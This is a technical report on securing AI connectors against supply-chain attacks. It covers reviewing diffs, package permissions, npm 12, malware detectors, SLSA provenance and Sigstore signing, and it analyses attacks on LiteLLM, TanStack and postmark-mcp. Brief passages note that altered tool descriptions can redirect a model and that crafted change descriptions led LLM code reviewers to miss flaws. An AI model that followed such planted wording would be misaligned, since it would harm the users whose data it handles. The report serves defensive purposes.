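| Read private files, messages or keys | Automated comparison, and a person reads changes to the connector's own code | The same, and the owner of the data approves the new access |
| Send, delete or spend | A person reads every changed line of the connector's own code | The same, and the owner of the account approves the new access |

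Dependencies run in the same process as the connector and share its access, but there are too many to read in full. A team can automatically compare each dependency's old and new versions and read only the updates that show a warning sign, such as a newly added install script or a new publisher.

### Comparing the published files

The reviewer should compare the published artifact with the last approved one, because malicious code in a release may not appear in the source repository. LiteLLM's March and October releases contained malicious code, none of which was in its public source.

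1. Keep a copy of each approved artifact and its hash. Without a copy, the reviewer has to read the whole package.
2. Download the new artifact without installing or starting it. npm has a command that shows the differences between two published versions.
3. Convert both versions to the same layout, so that renamed variables and moved lines do not hide the real changes.
4. Compare the lockfiles, and repeat the first three steps for every dependency whose version changed.
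5. Search the differences for the changes in the table below, then read the rest.
6. Run the new version with a test account that holds no real data. Use every tool and record what the connector sends.
7. Save the hash of the approved file, so that other machines install exactly what the reviewer examined.

Step 3 can save a lot of reading. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm*, Wyss, Tassio and colleagues (2025) found that a plain comparison of two versions was on average 78.8% smaller than the full package. Their own tool, which standardises the code and removes repeated parts, cut the amount of code by 95.4%.

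| Change | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| A new web address, email address or payment account | Data or money may go to a stranger |
| A file that runs at start-up | Code may run in unrelated programs, as with LiteLLM's ".pth" file |
| A new or altered install script | Code may run before anyone starts the connector |
| A new dependency | Another publisher's code gains the connector's access |
| A changed tool description | The model reads the description to decide when and how to use the tool, so new wording can redirect it |

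### The procedure applied to postmark-mcp

The publisher of the postmark-mcp connector added one line of code that copied users' mail to him. Koi found it at line 231 and reported no other change in version 1.0.16, so there was no new install script, start-up file or dependency for a reviewer to notice.

A check for added permissions would not have caught the update, because the connector already held the key to the mail account and had permission to send messages. The update added a blind-copy field to the connector's normal request to Postmark, which then delivered the copy. A firewall that allowed connections only to Postmark would therefore not have blocked it.

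A reviewer who read the changed line would have had a good chance of catching it, because it put an address at an unfamiliar domain into the code that sends customers' mail. A search for new email addresses would also have found it. The test in step 6 would have worked only if the reviewer sent an ordinary message, because the tool for template messages did not copy them to that address.

The publisher could have made the line harder to spot by assembling the address from fragments or hiding it in a release that rewrote hundreds of lines. He published the fifteen harmless versions in about two days, and reading each one would have been exhausting. A team with a cooldown could have skipped most of them and compared its approved version with the newest one old enough to install.

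People who first installed the connector at version 1.0.16 had no earlier approved version to compare it with. They could still have compared it with the official code in Postmark's repository, which the publisher had copied.

### Permissions for individual packages

Software can check for wider access automatically if each package has a list of permissions. Ferreira and colleagues designed a system for npm with separate permissions for the network, files and starting other programs. A fourth, called "all", covers language features that code could use to escape the other limits. The system blocks a package from loading any part of Node that it lacks permission for. A package must also hold every permission that its dependencies need, so its list shows their combined access.

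The researchers estimated that 31.9% of npm packages needed no permissions, while 58.7% needed "all", often only because a dependency did. They replayed past attacks on eslint-scope, event-stream and electron-native-notify. The last harmless version of each package needed no permissions, so the system blocked all three attacks. The average slowdown was 0.2%.

Only 27 of the 5,042 updates (0.5%) needed more permissions than the previous version, and 52% came from packages that needed none. A team could read the 27 closely and skip the 52%. However, a connector resembles a complete application more than a small library, and this approach would save much less review work for applications. Across 20 complete applications, only 6% of updates came from packages without permissions, and 86% came from packages that already had "all".

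*NodeShield* (Cornelissen and Balliu, 2025) extends the idea with seven permissions, including one for system information such as environment variables. It can infer a package's permissions from its last harmless version and enforce them on the next. It could stop 66 of 67 malicious samples, but most came from packages that were malicious from the start, and success often depended on a reviewer refusing the permissions the samples needed.

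NodeShield could stop eight of the nine malicious updates in the test. It missed the attack on node-ipc, a package for communication between programs, because the malicious code needed only file and network access, which the previous version already used. The malicious postmark-mcp update would have passed for the same reason.

NodeShield creates little review work once a project is running. In six server projects, updates to existing dependencies required reviewing fewer than one new permission per change to the dependency list. New dependencies required more, up to an average of 12.8 in one project. NodeShield added less than a millisecond to response times but increased memory use by 43% to 251%. *GoLeash* (2025) applies a similar approach to Go packages.

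A permission could have stopped the postmark-mcp attack only if it limited who the connector could email. Ferreira and colleagues considered finer permissions, such as access to a single folder, but rejected them because they would make the system slower and more complicated.

### Install scripts after npm 12

npm 12 applies a simple permission to one kind of code, the install script. The target is well chosen. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, found that 72.2% of 6,420 malicious npm releases used install scripts, and cite an earlier finding that only 2.2% of npm packages have one.

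GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) explains that npm now runs a dependency's install script only if the user has allowed it. npm saves the list of approved packages in package.json, where a reviewer can see any change. Version 12 also blocks a compilation step that npm used to start automatically for any package with a file named binding.gyp. Gooding's *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (2026) reports that attackers had used that file to run code without declaring an install script.

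npm skips unapproved scripts, prints a warning and completes the installation. Some legitimate packages then fail when a program loads them, because the skipped script would have compiled part of their code. This gives users a reason to approve scripts quickly. npm's approval tool shows the command that each script runs, but not which files the script reads or which servers it contacts. Gooding also notes that the new default protects only against packages the user has not already approved.

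The block gives reviewers time to examine the files on disk between installation and first use. Launching a connector through npx doesn't allow this time, because npx runs the package as soon as it has downloaded it.

Blocking install scripts doesn't stop code that runs when a program loads or uses a package. On 14 July 2026, within a week of npm 12's release, attackers published five malicious versions of four packages from AsyncAPI, a project for describing how programs exchange messages. Microsoft (2026) found that none of these versions had an install script. The attackers had put a scrambled loader in a file that programs load during normal use. The loader started a hidden process that downloaded a larger program, which let the attackers control the machine remotely.

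The attack shows how easily malware can do without install scripts. Despite the timing, the attackers may not have been responding to npm 12, since LiteLLM 1.82.7 had already used the same kind of trigger in March. Comparing the artifacts would have revealed scrambled code that starts another program, an odd addition to a package of specification files.

### How well people find malicious code

Malicious code can stay in public view for a long time. Ferreira and colleagues report that the attack on event-stream went unnoticed for two and a half months and 8 million downloads. The original maintainer had handed the project to the attacker, who had offered to help.

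Guo and colleagues provide some evidence on how well experts judge suspicious code. Three specialists with doctorates in supply chain security examined 7,787 npm releases that earlier datasets or security advisories listed as malicious. They kept a release only if at least two of them found a recognisable malicious action in it, and removed 1,367 (17.6%) as false positives. All three agreed on 97.4% of the releases. Agreement between pairs of experts averaged 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

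The work took about 287 expert-hours, or just over two minutes per release for the three experts combined. They could work this fast because two detection tools had already marked the places to check. The figures therefore show that experts usually agree about flagged code, but not how often a reviewer would find one malicious line in an ordinary update, where nothing is marked and nearly every change is harmless.

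Organisations can share the work of reviewing updates. Mozilla's cargo-vet, a tool for Rust packages, records which versions a reviewer has examined and what standard each version met. A reviewer can certify just the changes between two versions, and other organisations can import the result. The tool reports an error if a project uses a version that nobody has certified or exempted. Sharing makes careful review more practical, but one careless audit can mislead everyone who imports it. cargo-vet does not cover npm or PyPI, which supply many connectors.

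*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) proposes repositories of software that people have certified for use by developers and AI agents. The paper presents a design without test results and lists large-scale certification as an unsolved problem.

### Automated malware detectors

Guo and colleagues tested 11 detectors on their 6,420 malicious releases and on 7,288 popular packages with no known malware. The table shows six of the results. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the study's counts and precision figures.

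| Detector | How it decides | Malicious releases found | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | A language model compares the code with known malware | 93.8% | 1.5% |
| GuardDog | Rules trace private data to network connections and check for suspicious scripts and links | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| SAP (XGBoost version) | Machine learning on statistical features of the files | 83.5% | 4.3% |
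| GENIE | Strict rules about the flow of data | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| SocketAI | A language model judges the code alone | 44.4% | 0.7% |
| Packj (without running the code) | Flags any use of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 85.5% |

The results differ so much because harmless and malicious programs use the same functions. A function that starts another program can run a build tool or give an attacker control of the machine. Packj flags that function wherever it appears, while GENIE's rule for stolen system data applies only when at least three kinds of data go to the same place.

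IntelGuard and SocketAI used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini. IntelGuard gave it similar cases drawn from more than 8,000 threat reports, whereas SocketAI prompted it to double-check anything it had found suspicious. The researchers rebuilt SocketAI from a published description, so its score does not measure Socket's commercial scanner.

Even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of work for a whole registry. Wyss and colleagues cite an estimate of 15 npm updates a minute, or 21,600 a day. A rate of 1.5% would produce about 320 false alarms daily, though the true number might be lower because popular packages trigger more false alarms. A team that scans 100 updates a week would have to check only one or two false alarms.

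npm faces the larger version of this problem. OpenSourceMalware quotes an April 2026 post in which GitHub's Zachary Steindler wrote that npm scanned every package version and that a person confirmed each detection before npm acted. In July, npm moved the scan to before publication. Malicious versions of @7nohe's code generator still appeared on the registry in late August.

The benchmark probably overstates how well detectors would find a trojanised connector. It tested whole packages, and attackers had not tried to hide the malware in 80.3% of the malicious releases. Two of GuardDog's 22 rules, for install scripts and suspicious links, produced more than 90% of its detections, and npm 12 gives attackers a reason to avoid install scripts. Detectors can also become less effective as malware changes. One version of SAP found 87% of the malware from 2021 but only 39% of that from 2023, because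 newer malware was simpler and looked more like ordinary code.

Combining detectors helps if they miss different malicious releases. IntelGuard and a version of the machine-learning tool MalPacDetector together found 97.2% of the malicious releases, with a false-alarm rate of about 2.8%. Adding Packj to GuardDog was a poor trade-off because it found 665 more malicious releases but added 6,015 false alarms.

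### Language models that read the changes

Wyss and colleagues gave three language models the differences between package versions, instead of whole packages, and asked whether each update was malicious. All three models flagged all 209 malicious updates, which comprised 46 past updates and 163 copies of well-known packages with malware added. Of 2,000 ordinary updates, GPT-4o flagged 8, GPT-4 Turbo 16 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 75. RogueOne, an older kind of analyser that traces data flow, flagged 39 of the 46 past malicious updates and 124 ordinary ones.

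The perfect detection score is less impressive than it looks. The 163 copies appear to come from a single campaign and contain similar cryptocurrency miners, and 33 of the 46 past updates stole data from web forms. The researchers also found that mild disguises written to confuse language models could get malicious code past them.

Datadog, a monitoring company, uses a cheaper arrangement for its own software and its customers' packages. A low-cost model screens each change, and a stronger one investigates anything suspicious by opening files and checking the author's history. Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues report in *From single pull requests to full software packages* that the second stage reduced false alarms from 17 to none on 690 test changes. The system also detected 95.5% of confirmed malicious packages in the company's collection. It flagged a new attack on node-ipc in May 2026 within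 five minutes, and Datadog informed customers less than 50 minutes later. Checking a median-sized package cost an estimated 2.5 cents. These are the company's own figures, from a dataset it assembled.

Attackers can also try to influence the model through text around the code. In an experiment described in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), carefully written descriptions of proposed changes led automated reviewers to miss 32 of 33 real security flaws. Cruder attempts could backfire by raising suspicion. In another test, on 100 samples, misleading comments had no significant effect on the most capable models. These experiments used accidental flaws, so the results may differ for malicious updates.

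In one of the studies that *Trusting the Tool* summarises, removing unverifiable comments protected models better than telling them to distrust the comments. Wyss and colleagues' method already strips comments before the model sees the code. Tool descriptions are harder because the reviewer cannot remove them and has to check their wording. They are usually short, so a person can read each changed description separately.

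## Build provenance and the SLSA levels

Reviewing a connector's source code protects users only if the published file comes from that source. LiteLLM's malicious releases of March and October 2026 did not come from the project's source code. Build provenance addresses this gap by recording where, when and how a build platform made a file. The usual format comes from Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, pronounced "salsa"), an industry specification that also grades how hard such a record is to forge.

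### What a provenance statement contains

Suppose the mail connector's pipeline builds version 1.4.2 on GitHub Actions. The table shows a shortened, invented provenance statement for the file, using SLSA's field names.

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| subject | mail-connector-1.4.2.tgz, SHA-256 hash 7c1e…90ab | The artifact |
| builder.id | GitHub Actions on a GitHub-hosted machine | The platform that ran the build |
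| buildType | GitHub Actions workflow | The kind of build, which determines how to read the parameters |
| externalParameters | Repository example-mail/connector, tag v1.4.2, workflow release.yml | Instructions from outside the platform |
| internalParameters | Type of machine | Settings the platform chose |
| resolvedDependencies | Commit 4be9…c27d of the repository | Inputs to the build |
| metadata | Run 5512, 09:14 to 09:21 UTC | The individual run, for finding its logs |

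Anyone who can start a build may be able to choose its external parameters, so users have to check them. The platform sets the internal parameters, which users can ignore if they trust the platform. The example gives a commit as well as a tag because a tag can later point to a different commit.

The list of inputs in a build's provenance is often incomplete. If a build script downloads a second script, which then downloads an archive, both downloads belong on the list. But SLSA requires only a best effort to make the list complete, even at its highest build level, so the list may omit a trojanised tool that the pipeline used.

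SLSA lets the build job supply the artifact's hash itself, because a job can copy any file from its input to its output and then truthfully claim to have produced it. An attacker who claims to have built the genuine connector in another repository gains nothing, since the provenance names the wrong repository. The danger is malicious code that runs inside the genuine build, because it can obtain genuine provenance for a malicious file.

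### Checking a release against expected values

Provenance protects users only if someone checks it. The verification guide in SLSA's *Build* assumes that the user, or a program acting for the user, already has a list of trusted build platforms and a set of expected values for the package. For each platform, the list gives the keys or identities that may sign for it and the highest SLSA level at which the user trusts it. For the mail connector, the expected values could be GitHub's hosted machines, the repository example-mail/connector, the workflow release.yml and a version tag, with no further parameters.

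The program then checks each new release:

1. Compute the artifact's hash and compare it with the one in the statement.
2. Verify the statement's signature.
3. Confirm that this signer may vouch for the named build platform. GitHub can sign for GitHub Actions, for example, but not for Google Cloud Build.
4. Look up the level at which the user trusts the platform, and compare it with the minimum the user requires.
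5. Compare the build platform, repository, build type and external parameters, including the workflow, with the expected values.
6. Refuse the release if any check fails, if the statement contains an unfamiliar external parameter, or if there is no statement.

The tag changes with every version, so the program needs a rule for which tags to accept instead of one fixed value. A cautious user can also repeat the check for the connector's dependencies, but must stop at some point, because even a compiler was built with an earlier compiler.

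SLSA describes several ways to obtain the expected values. Under "trust on first use", the program accepts the provenance of the first version it receives and raises an alert if a later one differs. This needs no help from the publisher, but it cannot show that the first version was safe. Publishers can instead declare the values. An attacker who can edit that declaration can make a malicious release pass, so SLSA suggests requiring a second person's approval for changes to it. Go avoids a separate declaration because a Go package's name is also the address of its source repository.

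A registry can run the check when a publisher uploads a file, which protects every user at once. A check on the user's own machine also detects a file replaced in the registry or in transit.

### Why any valid attestation is not enough

Anyone can put malicious code in a new GitHub repository, build it there and receive valid provenance. The provenance will correctly name the attacker's repository, but a program that checks only the signature and the hash will accept the file because it doesn't compare that repository with the one the user expected.

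The table applies both tests to attacks described in SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* for version 1.0 of the specification. It assumes the weaker test accepts any build platform whose signature it can verify.

| What the attacker does | Signature and hash only | Comparison with expected values |
|---|---|---|
| Builds from a malicious copy of the repository | Accepts | Refuses: wrong repository |
| Builds from an unprotected branch of the official repository | Accepts | Refuses: wrong branch |
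| Runs a debugging workflow instead of the release workflow | Accepts | Refuses: wrong workflow |
| Adds a compiler setting that changes the program's behaviour | Accepts | Refuses: unexpected parameter |
| Builds on a platform that is easier to compromise | Accepts | Refuses: wrong platform |
| Alters the artifact after the build | Refuses | Refuses |
| Changes the repository name in the signed statement | Refuses | Refuses |

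The weaker test therefore detects tampering with a finished file or its statement, but accepts every build that should not have happened.

### Build levels 1 to 3

SLSA's Build Track grades how far users can trust the provenance. SLSA's *Build* lists the levels in the current specification, version 1.2. At Level 0, the software meets none of the requirements.

| Level | Main requirement | What forgery takes |
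|---|---|---|
| Build Level 1 | Provenance exists, though it may be unsigned | Almost nothing |
| Build Level 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| Build Level 3 | The platform isolates builds from one another and keeps signing keys away from the build steps | A vulnerability that most attackers could not exploit |

Level 1 helps guard against mistakes, such as a maintainer building a release from a commit that isn't in the official repository. At Level 2, the platform must have some control to stop its customers from tampering with the provenance statement, but SLSA sets no minimum strength for that control. Level 2 is meant to deter people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired.

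At Level 3, the SLSA specification says a build must not be able to read the platform's secrets, affect another build running at the same time, change the environment of a later build, or insert false entries into a cache that another build uses. The platform also must not offer a service through which outsiders can influence a build, unless the provenance records every such interaction.

Level 3 is "limited to ensuring that a well-intentioned build runs securely". The build may still download tools from the internet. The connector's level also does not depend on the levels of its dependencies, so a connector with Level 3 provenance can install a library that has no provenance.

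SLSA also does not cover publishers who set out to distribute malware. The publisher of postmark-mcp could have built version 1.0.16 on a Level 3 platform, and the connector would still have copied users' mail to him. But he would have had to put the malicious line in the repository named in the provenance, where anyone could have found it if the repository was public.

*From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a slide deck from the software security organisation OWASP, proposes a practical test for Level 3, which a platform fails if an attacker who fully controls a build job can "still produce a trusted attestation". A platform that signs inside the job fails because the attacker can sign anything. Taken literally, though, the test requires more than Level 3 provides. An isolated signer prevents the attacker from lying about the repository or the workflow, but it will still sign a true statement about a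 malicious file that the job produced.

### The Source Track

The Build Track assumes an attacker who can start builds and publish to the registry but cannot write to the source repository. SLSA dropped its rules for source code from version 1.0 to concentrate on builds, and version 1.2 restored them as a separate Source Track. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
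| Source Level 1 | The project keeps its code in a version control system, such as Git |
| Source Level 2 | The hosting service preserves the history and records who made each change, when, and under which rules |
| Source Level 3 | The service continuously enforces the project's own rules on chosen branches and tags |
| Source Level 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change on protected branches |

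The track also forbids moving or deleting release tags. In March 2026, attackers turned trusted versions of trivy-action into malware by moving its release tags.

Under the Source Track, a rule such as requiring tests before every change counts as continuously enforced from the first change made after the project switched it on. If an administrator switches the rule off and someone adds a change, the count starts again. The October attacker switched off the restrictions on LiteLLM's releaser repository, which builds and publishes the package, and then altered the repository. That alteration would have broken the record of continuous enforcement, and a policy requiring an unbroken record could have blocked the release.

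For that to work, the hosting service must issue these records and someone must check them. In documentation based on a June 2025 draft, SLSA still called its own tool for GitHub a proof of concept.

An attacker who takes over two accounts that can approve changes can supply both of the approvals Source Level 4 requires. The October attacker held two LiteLLM engineers' tokens but could not get a change to the releaser repository approved, because few people had the right to approve changes there. SLSA's ideas for a future version include a ban on tokens that work for whoever holds them. The Source track also lets projects permanently exempt trusted bots, such as Dependabot, from two-person review. If an exempt bot merges a trojanised update, the branch can keep its Level 4 status.

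### Summary attestations

An npm project can easily have more than 80 dependencies, and few users could set expected provenance values for all of them. A verification summary attestation lets someone else set those values and check the provenance against them. SLSA defines this attestation as a statement by a named verifier that an artifact has passed a check against a given policy. People who trust the verifier do not need to see the original provenance.

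A company's security team could check the mail connector and all its dependencies once, then sign a summary. Each employee's machine would then check one signature and one hash. According to SLSA, the summary can also state the dependencies' levels, so the company could refuse a connector that relies on libraries without provenance. However, an attacker who compromises the verifier can approve anything.

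The Source Track uses the same format. The hosting service issues a summary for each version of the source, listing its repository, commit and source level. A user who requires both this summary and build provenance can check how the code entered the repository and how the platform built it.

### The check applied to three attacks

The algorithm gives a different kind of answer for each of the three best-documented attacks of 2026. The October column is partly an inference.

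| Check | LiteLLM, March | TanStack, May | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance present | Almost certainly not | Yes | Probably |
| Hash and signature | Nothing to check | Valid | Probably valid |
| Build platform | Nothing to check | As expected | Probably as expected |
| Repository and workflow | Nothing to check | As expected | Probably as expected |
| Result | Refused, but so were clean releases | Accepted | Probably accepted |

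In March, TeamPCP used a stolen token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. Such an upload has no provenance from the project's pipeline, and the missing provenance would be a clear warning if every earlier release had included it.

Earlier LiteLLM releases almost certainly had no attestations. PyPI provides attestations through trusted publishing, and it reported that LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing only after the attack. Boost Security also identified the project's pipeline as CircleCI, which PyPI did not list among the platforms that support trusted publishing. This is inferred from how LiteLLM published its packages, without inspecting each release.

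The clean LiteLLM versions also lacked provenance, so its absence could not have identified the malicious ones. A user who required provenance could not have used LiteLLM at all, while a user relying on trust on first use would have accepted the malicious versions because they lacked provenance just as earlier releases had. LiteLLM has since moved to trusted publishing, which makes the same attack easier to detect because a direct upload with a stolen token would now differ from the releases before it.

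In the TanStack attack, by contrast, the attacker's code ran inside the project's own release job, and all 84 malicious versions had valid provenance. According to SLSA, the provenance statements listed a GitHub-hosted machine, the repository TanStack/router, and the workflow release.yml on the main branch. These details were all correct, so a user who followed every step of the algorithm would have accepted the packages.

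The one visible anomaly was that the release runs failed. The values that users compare do not include a run's result, and standard verification tools do not check it. The provenance format has an optional field that identifies the run, which a monitoring service could use to look up the result. An installer could not rely on this in the first minutes, because the packages were on npm before the runs finished.

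### What LiteLLM 1.107.0's provenance could show

In October the attacker made LiteLLM's releaser repository fetch code from a different source. *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* (Neely, 2026) describes that source as a "lookalike repository". Whether provenance could have exposed the switch depends on which repository the provenance recorded.

The malicious release probably had attestations, because LiteLLM was using trusted publishing by then and stated that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the release. However, "signed" could refer to the project's container images, which it had also been signing since the spring. Wang also describes the signing of the release but does not give the contents of any attestation.

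If the package had provenance in the usual form for GitHub builds, the provenance most likely named the releaser repository, because the release workflow ran there. The workflow downloaded the malicious repository as an input, so that repository would have appeared only in the list of inputs, if at all, since the list does not have to be complete. A user who checked for the releaser repository and its usual workflow would have found both.

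The separate releaser was a security measure. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* notes that LiteLLM split off its release repository after the March attack. The split protected the publishing rights from the rest of the project's build jobs, but it probably made provenance less informative. A provenance statement that names the releaser identifies the workflow that packaged the code, but not where the code came from.

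SLSA's design advice has a similar side effect. It recommends keeping build settings in repository files instead of passing them as parameters, so that users have fewer values to compare. If LiteLLM had passed the code's address as a parameter, a user could have noticed the unfamiliar repository. With the address in a file, the change would have appeared only as a new commit in the releaser repository. Users do not normally compare commits, because they differ between releases. But a releaser repository may change much less often than the software it publishes, so an unfamiliar commit there could justify an alert.

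LiteLLM could require its workflow to list the fetched repository and commit as inputs, and users could then compare them with the official source. This would catch an honest mistake or a careless attacker. At Build Level 2, however, SLSA allows the build job to list the inputs itself, so an attacker who controls the workflow could list the official repository instead.

### Did the TanStack attack defeat Level 3?

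After the attack in May, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that every malicious TanStack version had a "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestation". Others reported the same. If this were right, the strictest level of the Build Track would have failed in its first widely reported test against a worm.

The SLSA project replied that the statements were valid but the level was wrong. npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2, because a hosted platform generates and signs it. Level 3 also requires isolation, and the attack worked because the builds lacked it. One build poisoned a cache that another build used, and code in the second build read the token that gave access to signing.

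SLSA is right about the label. Its provenance format has no field for declaring a level. Users have to infer the level from the identity of the build platform, and two users may trust the same platform to different levels. A valid signature therefore cannot show that a build met Level 3. A platform that lets one job poison another's cache does not meet the published Level 3 requirements, even if a badge or news report labels it that way.

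SLSA's second argument, that a Level 3 platform would have prevented the attack, is true but partly circular. Level 3 forbids cache poisoning, so a build that suffers from it by definition doesn't meet Level 3. The argument helps a connector's publisher only if a platform prevents cache poisoning in practice. On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own. SLSA acknowledges that this moves trust from each developer to whoever controls the shared workflow. That workflow must also avoid caches that less trusted jobs can write to, or the same poisoned files could enter the build.

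Isolating builds from one another would also leave other attacks possible. If TanStack's release job had downloaded a trojanised build tool, the malicious code would have run inside a properly isolated build, and the platform would have signed an accurate statement about a malicious package. *Threats & mitigations* treats compromised build tools as outside the scope of version 1.0 and recommends pinning build tools by hash.

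SLSA concedes that provenance cannot show whether the code that ran was the code the publisher meant to run. Once an attacker has taken over a trusted workflow, no policy on the resulting attestation can repair the damage. In SLSA's words, "the evidence is accurate, but the build was not what the producer intended". VentureBeat reached much the same conclusion, writing that provenance identifies where a build took place but not whether anyone authorised it. The two sides disagree about the SLSA level, but hardly at all about what a user could have learned from the provenance statements.

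They differ more on the remedy. Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at Endor Labs, told VentureBeat that the important control was the scope of trusted publishing. She said a project should let only one workflow on one branch publish, not the whole repository. The advice is sensible, but it would not have stopped this attack, because the malicious code was already running in the right workflow on the right branch. VentureBeat makes the same correction in its own checklist.

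VentureBeat reported that Socket's scanner, which checks package contents, flagged all 84 malicious versions within six minutes of publication, while provenance checks flagged none.

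## Sigstore signing and trusted publishing

Build provenance helps users only if they can tell who signed it. In older systems, a maintainer kept one private signing key for years, and users had to find the matching public key and hope that nobody had stolen the private one. With Sigstore, a free public signing service, a build job uses a new key once and throws it away. Users then check which workflow signed a file instead of which key.

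The 2022 paper *Sigstore: Software Signing for Everybody* described Sigstore's design and analysed how an attacker might defeat it. Sigstore has since rebuilt its public log, but the main steps are the same.

### Signing one release

Suppose the mail connector's release job has built version 1.4.2 and, at 09:20 UTC, has to sign the provenance statement that contains the package's hash. Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes the procedure. With the current log, the signing program inside the job works as follows:

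1. It requests an OIDC token from GitHub. The token identifies the repository, workflow and tag, and names Sigstore as the intended recipient.
2. It creates a temporary pair of keys, one private and one public.
3. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, and proves that it holds the private key.
4. Fulcio checks the token, enters the new certificate in a public log and issues it. The certificate ties the public key to the workflow release.yml in example-mail/connector at tag v1.4.2. It expires after ten minutes.
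5. The program signs the provenance statement with the private key.
6. It obtains a signed timestamp for the signature from a separate service.
7. It sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log of signatures, which returns proof that it has added the entry.
8. It discards the private key and uploads the signed statement, certificate, timestamp and proof with the package.

Developers call this "keyless signing", although a key exists for a few minutes. A thief who finds the key an hour later can't use it, because any new signature would be timestamped after the certificate expired.

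Step 6 is new because Rekor version 2, which Sigstore released on 10 October 2025, no longer supplies the time itself. Sigstore's developers therefore had to change their signing programs to use a timestamp service.

### Checking a signature after the certificate expires

A user who downloads the connector six months later can still check the signature. The verifying program first needs authentic copies of the public keys of Fulcio, Rekor and the timestamp service. Sigstore distributes them through The Update Framework, a system that also lets it replace or revoke a compromised key. The program then does the following:

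1. Confirm that Fulcio signed the certificate and entered it in the certificate log.
2. Compare the workflow in the certificate with the one the user expects.
3. Verify the signature with the certificate's public key, and compare the hash in the signed statement with that of the downloaded file.
4. Confirm that the timestamp falls between 09:20 and 09:30, while the certificate was valid.
5. Verify the proof that Rekor contains the entry.

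The certificate's expiry limits when the job can sign, and the timestamp shows that it signed before the certificate expired. The signature therefore stays valid for years without a long-lived key. Short lifetimes also reduce the need to revoke certificates, a design goal for Fulcio according to Sigstore's *Security Model*.

Step 2 is essential because anyone with a GitHub account can get a certificate. According to the *Threat Model*, even a fully checked signature shows only that someone controlled the named workflow at that time, not that they had any right to.

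### How outsiders check the log

Rekor is an append-only log, which means that its operator can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without detection. The method is a tree of hashes. Suppose the log has eight entries with hashes h1 to h8, and H(a, b) is the hash of two values joined together. Rekor combines neighbouring hashes until only one, the root, is left:

- h12 = H(h1, h2), and likewise h34, h56 and h78
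- h1234 = H(h12, h34) and h5678 = H(h56, h78)
- root = H(h1234, h5678)

Rekor supplies h4, h12 and h5678 to prove that it contains entry 3. The verifier computes h3 from the entry, combines it with these three hashes and compares the result with the root. A proof for a log of n entries needs about log₂(n) hashes, which is about 30 for a billion entries.

A similar proof shows that the log has only grown. An observer who saved the root when the log had four entries has h1234. Rekor now supplies h5678, and the observer checks that H(h1234, h5678) equals the new root. If the operator had altered or deleted any of the first four entries, the check would fail.

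A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show one to users and the other to maintainers. Each log would pass these checks, so observers have to compare the roots they receive. Independent "witnesses" can do this routinely by signing a root only if it extends the last one they signed. Sigstore's *Rekor v2* announced built-in support for witnesses, and the log software's 10 November 2025 release turned it on. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* adds that the new log consists of static files, which are cheaper to serve than a live database.

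### What a maintainer learns from the log, and when

The mail connector's maintainers can spot a problem by checking Rekor for signatures from release.yml on days when they made no release. Sigstore's free tool, rekor-monitor, runs as a GitHub job and searches the log for chosen identities. The *Threat Model* says that the tool handles only the most common type of entry and needs an exact match, although the developers planned to add flexible matching. Exact matching is awkward for releases because the identity can include the tag, which changes with each version. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* announced a copy of the log in a database that anyone can query, which is useful for searches after an incident.

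Monitoring cannot stop the first bad release. Rekor accepts any valid signature without the maintainer's approval, and users can install the package seconds later. If users downloaded a bad release as fast as they downloaded the malicious LiteLLM versions in March, they would download it about 7,800 times in the ten minutes a maintainer might take to read an alert. Logging does make it hard to misuse an identity in secret, and gives investigators a record that the attacker cannot erase.

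The March attackers uploaded LiteLLM directly with a stolen token, so they did not need a Sigstore signature and a monitor would have found nothing. Maintainers therefore also need the registry to notify them whenever it accepts a new version. GitHub describes a related warning sign, a package that suddenly stops using trusted publishing, which researchers treat as a reason to look for stolen credentials.

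The table adapts the *Threat Model*'s analysis to the separate timestamp service.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do | How others could find out |
|---|---|---|
| A maintainer's GitHub account | Sign anything that the account's workflows may sign | The maintainer sees unexpected log entries |
| GitHub's token service | Sign as any GitHub workflow | Maintainers see unexpected log entries |
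| Fulcio | Issue certificates in anyone's name | Maintainers see certificates they did not request |
| The timestamp service | Backdate a signature, if the attacker also has the old private key | Rekor gains an entry long after the supposed signing time |
| Rekor | Hide entries or show people different logs | Monitors and witnesses compare roots |
| Sigstore's root keys | Replace every other service | Monitors may notice, but Sigstore cannot recover without those keys |

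Sigstore protects the root keys by keeping them offline with holders in different organisations. The *Threat Model* describes an arrangement in which three of five holders must sign a change.

### Trusted publishing on npm and PyPI

Signing shows where a release came from, but the registry must still decide whether to accept it. With trusted publishing, the registry bases that decision on an OIDC token. PyPI introduced trusted publishing in 2023, and GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) announced it for npm in July 2025.

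On npm, a maintainer enters the GitHub owner, the repository, the workflow's filename and, optionally, an environment (a set of GitHub rules for sensitive jobs). npm compares these settings with the job's token and, if they match, returns an upload credential that expires within minutes. PyPI works much the same way.

Both registries use Sigstore to attach attestations:

- **npm:** The npm program creates the provenance statement inside the build job, signs it and uploads it with the package. npm's *Trusted publishers* says that this happens automatically only if both the repository and the package are public. The registry adds a second attestation, signed with its own key, which confirms that it accepted that version.
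- **PyPI:** The standard publishing component for GitHub signs an attestation for each file. PyPI checks the signature, the file's hash and the publisher's identity during the upload, then offers the attestation for download alongside the file. PyPI has supported this since November 2024.

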